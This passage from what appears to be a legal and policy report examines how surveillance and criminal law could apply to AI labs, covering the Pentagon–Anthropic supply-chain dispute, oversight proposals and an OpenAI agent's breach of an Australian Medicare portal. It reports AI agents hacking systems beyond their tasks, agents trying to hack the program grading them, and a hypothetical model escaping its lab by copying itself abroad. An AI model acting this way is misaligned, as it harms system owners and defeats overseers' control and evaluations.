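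| **Foreign control** | Probable cause that a foreign government directs and controls the company, openly or secretly | The FISA court | A Delaware start-up that takes its orders from a ministry in Beijing |
| **Work for a foreign power** | Probable cause that the company knowingly spies or commits sabotage for a foreign power, or knowingly helps someone who does | The FISA court | A lab that secretly gives a foreign spy service its customers' conversations |
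| **Crime** | For a search, probable cause that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. For a wiretap, the crime must also be on a list in the Wiretap Act, and ordinary methods must have failed or be likely to fail | An ordinary judge | A lab whose managers pay hackers to break into a rival |

These rules are settled, but applying the foreign-agent rule to a company takes some inference. The U.S. Code's *§ 1801. Definitions* includes corporations among the "persons" that can be agents of a foreign power, but it doesn't define when a corporation acts "knowingly". In criminal cases, courts hold a company responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the FISA court took the same approach, a lab could become a foreign agent if its chief executive gave a foreign government customers' conversations in exchange for chips. Unknowingly hiring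 a spy would not make the lab a foreign agent, because the spy would be working against it. The FBI could still tap the spy's phone, and would probably overhear a lot of the lab's business.

The police can search a lab that isn't a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the police had searched a student newspaper's office for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers. Nobody suspected the newspaper of anything, but the Supreme Court upheld the search. A judge could likewise let the FBI search a lab's servers for a criminal customer's conversations.

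A company does not become a lawful target by being powerful, secretive or dangerous. Keeping research secret is legal, and a lab that misses a report required by California's SB 53 faces a civil fine, not a criminal charge. FISA covers some dangerous groups that no foreign government controls, such as international terrorists and organisations that spread weapons of mass destruction. But the weapons provision applies only to organisations "not substantially composed of United States persons", which excludes most American labs. Building a model that could help someone make a virus also does not obviously count as spreading a weapon.

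In the Keith case, the Supreme Court suggested that Congress could write special wiretap rules for purely domestic threats, but Congress has never done so. If officials fear an American lab's model but see no foreign connection, they have to rely on the lab's cooperation, civil regulation or ordinary criminal law.

In an emergency, police might be able to enter a data centre without a warrant, for example if its staff reported that a model was shutting down a hospital's power. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed police to enter a house without a warrant to stop a violent fight. Applying that case to a data centre is an inference, because the people in danger were inside the building that police entered. Officers could stay only as long as the emergency lasted.

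### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. The department had earlier cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department also gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

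That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

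A June 2026 presidential memorandum prohibited using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The memorandum does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that is legal.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, though the government later conceded that no statute allowed him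 to order that boycott.

The department relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives it a similar power but defines the risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge the two decisions in different courts.

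On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the section 3252 case. She held that section 3252 was meant for covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising it. In a four-page memo that was its entire justification, the department warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access its models once they are on military systems. The government's lawyers backed away from that argument and said instead that they could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press.

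On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the opposite result under the 2018 Act. The majority held that the Act does not require bad intent, so the label could depend on "what Anthropic does, not why", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

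The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the label under the 2018 Act remained in force.

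The Pentagon has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that might object to its operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered exceptions to its bans only if the military called to ask permission in real time. But the Pentagon could have avoided this by buying from someone else, as Anthropic agreed it was free to do.

### Why the label gives no power to spy

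Both statutes cover what the government buys. They let the Pentagon refuse a company's products, but they don't authorize it to intercept the company's messages or search its offices. Section 3252 uses the word "surveil" to describe what a hostile supplier might do to the government.

The Justice Department also interpreted the section 3252 label narrowly in court. It said military contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers and could even use it to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

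The label doesn't help show that Anthropic is a foreign agent under FISA either. The appeals court thought the company's motives were irrelevant, but the FISA court would need probable cause to believe that Anthropic was knowingly working for a foreign power. The Pentagon's memo accused the company of hostility towards the department, not of working for a foreign power.

If the Pentagon had evidence that Anthropic planned to corrupt the models it supplied, the FBI could investigate. Sabotaging military equipment is a crime whoever does it, but FISA applies only if the saboteur is working for a foreign power. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, so a judge would presumably have refused a criminal warrant as well.

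Intelligence officials have one role under section 3252. The Pentagon's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the department applies the label. That office may therefore have to study an American supplier, but it would need separate authority to collect any information about the company. In Anthropic's case, the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Lin held that this broke the department's rules.

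The appeals court's ruling could still weaken labs' control over what intelligence agencies do with their models. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the ruling stands, a lab that tried to stop the agency from using a borrowed model for espionage might risk the same label, although no court has considered that situation.

### The Medicare breach

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can break the law without anyone at the lab intending it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from an Australian government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released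 in November.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company's models reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

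The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) learned of the breach on 15 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

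In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared early findings sooner.

### Who is the target when software acts alone?

Suppose the agent had broken into an American government portal instead, and the FBI wanted to monitor it. FISA defines a "person" as an individual "or any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". The definition doesn't mention software, so it would cover the agent only if the agent counts as an "entity".

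The word "entity" probably doesn't cover an AI agent. The words around it all describe organisations, and courts usually interpret a vague word in a list in light of its neighbours, but apparently no court has ruled on the point. An AI agent also can't be an "agent of a foreign power", because FISA requires such an agent to be a person.

The government would therefore need to find a person, company or foreign government behind the software. If Russian intelligence had sent the agent, Russian intelligence would be the target and the agent's messages would be part of that service's communications. If OpenAI had asked the agent only to research medical spending, OpenAI would be the only plausible target, but the FISA court could not approve a wiretap because the company did not know what the agent was doing and was not working for a foreign power.

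FISA generally requires a court order to intercept messages on a cable in the United States if they are "to or from a person" in the country. A court would probably treat messages between two AI agents on a lab's own network as the lab's messages, just as it would treat an automatic email from the lab's payroll system. A government lawyer could argue instead that no person is involved when one agent writes to another. That interpretation would leave a lot of the lab's research unprotected, because its agents may discuss experiments with each other all day.

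### The exception for computer trespassers

The FBI might not need a court order to watch the agent inside the portal. Since 2001 the Wiretap Act has let investigators intercept the messages of a "computer trespasser", meaning a person who uses a computer without authorisation, if they meet four conditions:

- The computer's owner or operator authorises the interception.
- The investigators are lawfully conducting an investigation.
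- They have reasonable grounds to believe the messages will be relevant to it.
- They intercept only messages to or from the trespasser.

FISA excludes such interceptions from its rule on wiretaps inside the country. Its separate rule on deliberately targeting an American company probably wouldn't apply either, because it covers only messages the company could reasonably expect to be private. Under the Wiretap Act, a trespasser can't reasonably expect privacy on a computer it has broken into.

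All of this is settled for human hackers, but for AI agents it is unclear who the trespasser would be, since the Wiretap Act's definition of a person doesn't include software either. The trespasser is probably OpenAI, which is a person under the Act and used the portal through its agent. The definition of a trespasser doesn't require intent, so it shouldn't matter that the company didn't know what its agent was doing.

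However, the lab may not count as a trespasser, because the definition excludes anyone the computer's owner knows to have a contract to use it. OpenAI may well have had an account with Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents hacked it in July 2026. If so, the exception might not have applied, although it would have applied to a stranger who did the same thing.

Investigators could often avoid the question by relying on consent. A portal that exchanges messages with an intruder is one side of the conversation, so its owner can usually let the FBI monitor the messages. The trespasser exception matters more when an intruder uses one hacked computer to reach another, because the messages then only pass through the first computer.

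With either approach, the FBI could watch only what the agent sent and received at the victim's end. It would need OpenAI's consent or a judge's order to read the logs in the company's data centre.

### Could the FBI investigate the lab?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Companies as well as individuals can commit this crime. The Act also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, so an American prosecutor could at least consider a case about the Australian portal. The FBI and the Secret Service investigate such crimes, and the FBI takes the lead when a case involves espionage or foreign counterintelligence.

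On the known facts, a conviction seems very unlikely because intent would be hard to prove. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break into anything, and a prosecutor can't charge the agent itself.

Opening an investigation is much easier. The FBI needs only information pointing to a possible crime for a preliminary investigation, and at first nobody would know whether a person had directed the AI agent. A judge might approve a search of the lab before anyone knew. Investigators would want the staff's instructions to the AI agent, its logs and perhaps details of its training, so the FBI could learn a lot about an unreleased model by investigating an accident.

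A lab would find it harder to claim ignorance after several incidents. If managers knew that an agent regularly broke into websites but kept assigning it similar tasks, prosecutors could argue that they intended the break-ins or had deliberately avoided learning about them. Carelessness alone would not be enough for this crime.

### Australia can treat OpenAI as foreign

OpenAI is a foreign organisation to Australia's intelligence agencies, and software that hacks a government portal could clearly affect the country's security. OpenAI's American parent company is not an "Australian person", so the Australian Signals Directorate would not need special ministerial permission to collect intelligence on it. The agency probably would need that permission for an Australian subsidiary.

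Australian law would therefore allow the ASD to try to intercept OpenAI's messages in San Francisco to find out what else the company's AI agents had done, though doing so would probably break American law. Australia and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose members generally avoid spying on each other's citizens. This is a political understanding that OpenAI could not enforce in an Australian court.

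Australia's domestic agency, ASIO, has a less obvious role, because its definition of security does not easily cover an accidental break-in. Australian police would face much the same problem as the FBI, because the basic offence of unauthorised access to data under Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised.

The ASD was legally free to spy on OpenAI, but this did not help it detect the breach. OpenAI's models were in Australian government systems in June, and the ASD learned of it in September because OpenAI had emailed another agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that the breach led to cybersecurity investigations. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

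### A model that no one controls

Suppose an American lab's unreleased model copies itself to servers in Malaysia that it rents with stolen cryptocurrency. The lab can't shut it down, and nobody else is giving it instructions.

American law clearly lets the NSA target the Malaysian company that owns the servers, because it is a foreign organisation. It is less clear whether information about the model is foreign intelligence, because a runaway program from San Francisco is not a foreign government, organisation or person. The NSA could reasonably argue that it wanted to know what was happening on a foreign company's servers and whether a foreign government had found the copy. It could also argue that it needed the information to protect sensitive government computers, which is part of its job. These arguments would probably be enough, but they are inferred from rules about people and organisations.

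Section 702 allowed the government to target "persons" abroad. Even if Congress restores it, the NSA would have to name someone other than the model as the target, such as the server company, to collect the model's messages from an American email service. If the model pretended to be an American engineer, analysts might have to apply the rules that protect Americans until they realised they were reading a machine's messages. The real people it wrote to would keep whatever protection they had.

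An agency that obtained the copy would have the lab's most valuable secret without having targeted the lab, and would need an authorised reason to keep it. A lab that wanted the copy found would probably consent and explain how the model worked. If the lab had hidden the escape, it might be much less willing to help.

The FBI would have a stronger legal position if copies of a model reached American computers, because a search warrant identifies a place and doesn't have to name a suspect. In 2021 a judge let the bureau delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without telling the owners first. Another judge might approve a similar operation against the copies, particularly if they were breaking into other computers. But an American warrant has no force in Malaysia, so the FBI would have to ask the Malaysian police to seize the servers there.

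## Proposals to give governments a closer view

If an American lab breaks no law and has no ties to a foreign power, the government learns about its unreleased models mostly from the lab. Four proposals under discussion in 2026 are meant to help governments and AI companies learn more from each other or from outside experts. Only one involves spying on labs, and it assumes that countries have already agreed to stop developing more powerful AI.

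### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether Anthropic was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

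In November, Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for a law that would bind every frontier lab, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Labs would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Every frontier lab would have to admit evaluators. The other two principles would slow development, for example by making labs wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

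This law would cover models that a lab never sells, which the NSA's testing framework mostly misses. It would also let the government stop a lab from training or using such a model. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Government officials might see much less, because labs could give the most sensitive details to "independent evaluators and/or regulators". Depending on how Congress wrote the law, the government might get only the private evaluators' conclusions.

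In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. It needed no new law to do so, but Congress would have to act to bind the other labs, and Amodei argues that a single company that refuses could put the public at risk. His position has changed quickly. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed less outside scrutiny: regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

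The limits on spying would not restrict the evaluators, who don't work for an intelligence agency, but they would matter if an agency tried to use the evaluators. With narrow exceptions, an NSA officer could not take a job as an evaluator without telling the lab about the NSA connection, and the NSA could not ask an evaluator to do what the President's order forbids the agency to do. The FBI could try to recruit an evaluator as an informant, as it could any employee. Congress could reduce the risk of agencies using evaluators by letting them report only to the lab, the regulator and the public, except when they found evidence of a crime or an emergency.

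AI labs currently have a lot of control over what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when a finding depended on redacted evidence.

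Funding is another problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but concedes that nobody has settled how to fund this work, what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, which will also supply evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator hired them using fees it charged the labs, much as New York charges developers for the cost of its AI office.

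Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution.

### Full-time inspectors

Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests similarly stationing auditors in AI companies to check that they are obeying a ban on certain research. Inspectors could also enforce ordinary safety rules without a ban.

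A government inspector might see the same training logs and test results as a private evaluator, but would report to officials, and the lab could not redact the report. An inspection programme could be small, since only a handful of American companies develop frontier AI.

Placing government officials in AI labs' offices would need a new law. No federal statute authorises it, and the June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licence for AI models. The Fourth Amendment protects companies' premises too, so the programme would be safest from legal challenge if Congress first made AI a closely regulated industry, as it has done with nuclear power.

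The Trade Secrets Act would bar the inspector from giving a lab's secrets to a competitor, but it might not stop the regulator from passing them to the NSA. The NSA would still need its own reason to keep them. Congress could create a stronger barrier by listing the purposes for which the regulator may share a report and requiring a record each time it shares one.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. An inspector at a power station can check the plant against detailed technical rules, but AI has few equivalents. The nuclear inspector is also unlikely to learn much that a rival would pay for, whereas an inspector at an AI lab might read about a very valuable experimental result that can be stated in one sentence. Scher points out that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect.

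Scher also considers less intrusive methods. An AI system could scan a lab's code and flag only possible violations for inspectors, so they would not have to read the rest. But the inspectors would have to make sure that the lab ran the scan every time and that nobody had tricked the system. Labs could also keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Labs would probably find this easier to accept than a resident inspector, but it would provide weaker evidence.

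### Spying to verify an international halt

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, helped write a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligent AI by controlling chips and banning some research. No such treaty is in force, and Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Scher's paper starts from the draft and lists 28 ways to check that countries and companies are complying, including whistleblowers, search warrants and "standard intelligence gathering tools".

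He names OpenAI and Anthropic among the "high-risk" organisations because of their expertise. Governments could intercept such organisations' communications, look for payments that suggest secret hiring or chip rentals, and question researchers and people close to them. They could also run sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project.

Whether this would need new American law depends on which country is doing the monitoring. American law already allows the NSA to spy on DeepSeek, but a treaty might also require the United States to tolerate some monitoring by China. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use "national technical means", such as satellites, and prohibited the other from interfering. A similar clause might stop an American lab from hiding a data centre from Chinese satellites, but it would not by itself legalise an OpenAI engineer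 selling the company's secrets to Chinese intelligence.

American agencies would face much tighter limits when monitoring American labs. Secretly continuing banned research would not make a lab an agent of a foreign power, so the FISA court still could not approve a wiretap. The lab's domestic research would also not count as foreign intelligence, so the NSA could not collect it. If Congress made the research a crime, the FBI could get search warrants with the same evidence it needs for other crimes. To allow wiretaps as well, Congress would have to add the crime to the Wiretap Act's list of eligible offenses.

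Monitoring labs that are not suspected of wrongdoing would require a much bigger change. After the Keith ruling, routinely intercepting every lab's messages would probably violate the Fourth Amendment, even if a treaty required it.

Governments would face pressure to go that far, because some AI research leaves little physical trace. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight high-end chips' worth of computing to develop. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. A government that can't find the chips may monitor researchers instead, and Scher thinks tens of thousands of them could be relevant. Monitoring researchers would stop working if AI systems took over the research, as he expects them largely to do.

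Scher warns that these methods could lead to political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks and the suppression of legitimate research. He leaves most of the safeguards to later work, but suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that a researcher's own government could supervise interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for intrusive inspections. It lets one country demand a short-notice inspection of another, which has no right to refuse, though no country has ever demanded one.

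### The Senate's intelligence bill

Congress normally passes a law each year that authorises spending on intelligence and sets new rules for the agencies. The Senate intelligence committee sent its latest version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate in May. Section 701, its main provision on AI companies, would have the NSA share more intelligence with them.

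The bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center run a three-year pilot programme to warn companies about foreign spying, sabotage, theft and distillation. Companies with cleared staff could receive classified details. Only companies that provide AI services or infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could join, so a lab without such customers would be excluded even if Chinese spies were trying to steal from it. The bill also requires each participant to be a "United States citizen", by which the drafters presumably meant an American firm.

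The NSA would also get information from the companies. Its definition of threat information includes "observations, emerging concerns, or other inputs" from vendors and researchers about foreign attacks. A company that received a warning might, for instance, tell the agency where it kept the threatened model, but it would choose what to share, as it can today.

Section 701 explicitly gives the programme no power to collect intelligence on United States persons beyond what other laws already allow. It also bars the programme from setting standards for how companies develop AI, and forbids the NSA from excluding a company because of its political views. The ban on political exclusion would help a lab in Anthropic's position, but it would not settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

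Under section 701, companies could use the intelligence they received only to counter malicious foreign activity. Information they gave the government would be exempt from public records requests and would keep its trade secret status. But the section does not limit how agencies may use that information internally, so companies would have to rely on the Attorney General procedures. Senators could fix this by applying the same restriction to agencies.

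The NSA can already warn companies, so the programme would mostly make existing work more regular. Other parts of the bill would deny the Director of National Intelligence police powers and internal security functions, much as the 1947 Act denied them to the CIA.

### The case for letting agencies see more

A government that knows less about its own country's AI labs than about foreign ones could miss the most important developments in AI, many of which happen at home. A foreign spy service that recruited an engineer at an American lab might even know more about the lab than the American government does.

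METR's findings at Anthropic show how much outsiders can miss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the confidential version and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR then estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

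METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If research is moving this fast, a lab's quarterly summary could be badly out of date.

Amodei's own fears also support giving governments a closer view of AI companies. He writes that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Officials might have only hours to respond, and they would respond better if they already understood the lab's systems.

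The best argument for using intelligence agencies in particular is that inspectors see mostly what a company shows them. A lab could hide a project by keeping it off the computers that inspectors check, but an agency with an informant or a wiretap might still find it. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects.

Even Scher prefers to monitor known labs through automated checks of their code and of what they use their models for, rather than by spying. METR got its evidence with Anthropic's permission, and both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it. Stealing the same files would not have made the evidence any clearer. The Medicare breach is another reason to doubt the value of spying, since Australia's legal freedom to spy on OpenAI did not help it detect the intrusion.

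### The case for keeping them out

The Church Committee's findings and the FBI's more recent searches for political donors show that agencies can use data collected for one purpose for a different one. An AI lab might be an especially tempting political target. A federal judge has found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. An administration in a similar dispute could do more damage if it also had the company's internal messages.

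In June, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that the government had relied on secret interpretations of the law to spy on Americans. He warned that AI adds a second layer of secrecy because companies also keep their systems confidential. If the NSA misused a lab's data, both the agency and the lab might have reasons not to tell Congress.

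Agencies can also lose secrets. Guariglia points to EternalBlue, a method of breaking into computers that the NSA developed and kept for its own spying. Others got hold of it and used it in attacks. Stolen model weights could be at least as dangerous, and keeping a copy at the NSA would give thieves another place to steal them from.

Surveillance could also make researchers less candid. An engineer who thinks an agency is reading her messages might not write down her doubts about a model or her opinion of the President. This would harm free speech, and it would also harm safety because investigators often rely on such messages to work out what went wrong. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the government would have even more reason to keep quiet.

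Most of this evidence comes from other fields. Guariglia was mainly discussing how agencies use AI to watch ordinary people, and there is apparently no public case of an American agency misusing a lab's unreleased research. But the NSA took on its new role in testing models only in June, and most of its work is secret, so the lack of known abuses is not very reassuring.

### A civilian regulator

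Many people who want the government to know more about AI companies would have a civilian regulator, rather than intelligence agencies, collect the information. A regulator can publish its rules, answer to the courts and demand information without treating a company as a suspect.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how domestic regulation of frontier AI could develop in stages. Labs would first notify the government before large training runs. Later they might have to make a detailed case that a run was safe, as nuclear operators do, and eventually they might need regulators to approve the run. Regulators could also inspect data centres and decide whether a lab could release a high-risk model. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips.

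The regulator could sometimes check on a lab without seeing its secrets. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This works best for very large training runs, and Belfield accepts that his approach would be much less convincing if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power labs need.

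California and New York already have small civilian offices that receive labs' reports, but neither state has inspectors inside labs. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI policy worldwide. New York can already share what it receives with other government bodies. A civilian regulator protects labs from intelligence agencies only if the law restricts what it may pass on. A sensible rule would let the regulator share evidence of foreign spying with counterintelligence officials and evidence of crimes with the FBI, but not a lab's general research.

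The regulator would also need experts who can judge whether a model could break encryption or shut down a power station, and many of them work at the NSA. The regulator could borrow them, as CAISI has been able to do, and prohibit them from taking a lab's information back to their agency. They would still remember what they saw, but the NSA would not have the lab's files or a copy of its model.

A lab could still lie to a civilian regulator, which can't tap phones and whose inspectors might never learn of a project on hidden computers. Congress could make it a crime to conceal a frontier model from the regulator. The FBI could then investigate and ask a judge for a warrant without pretending that the lab was working for a foreign power. It would still need a lead, most likely from someone who worked at the lab.
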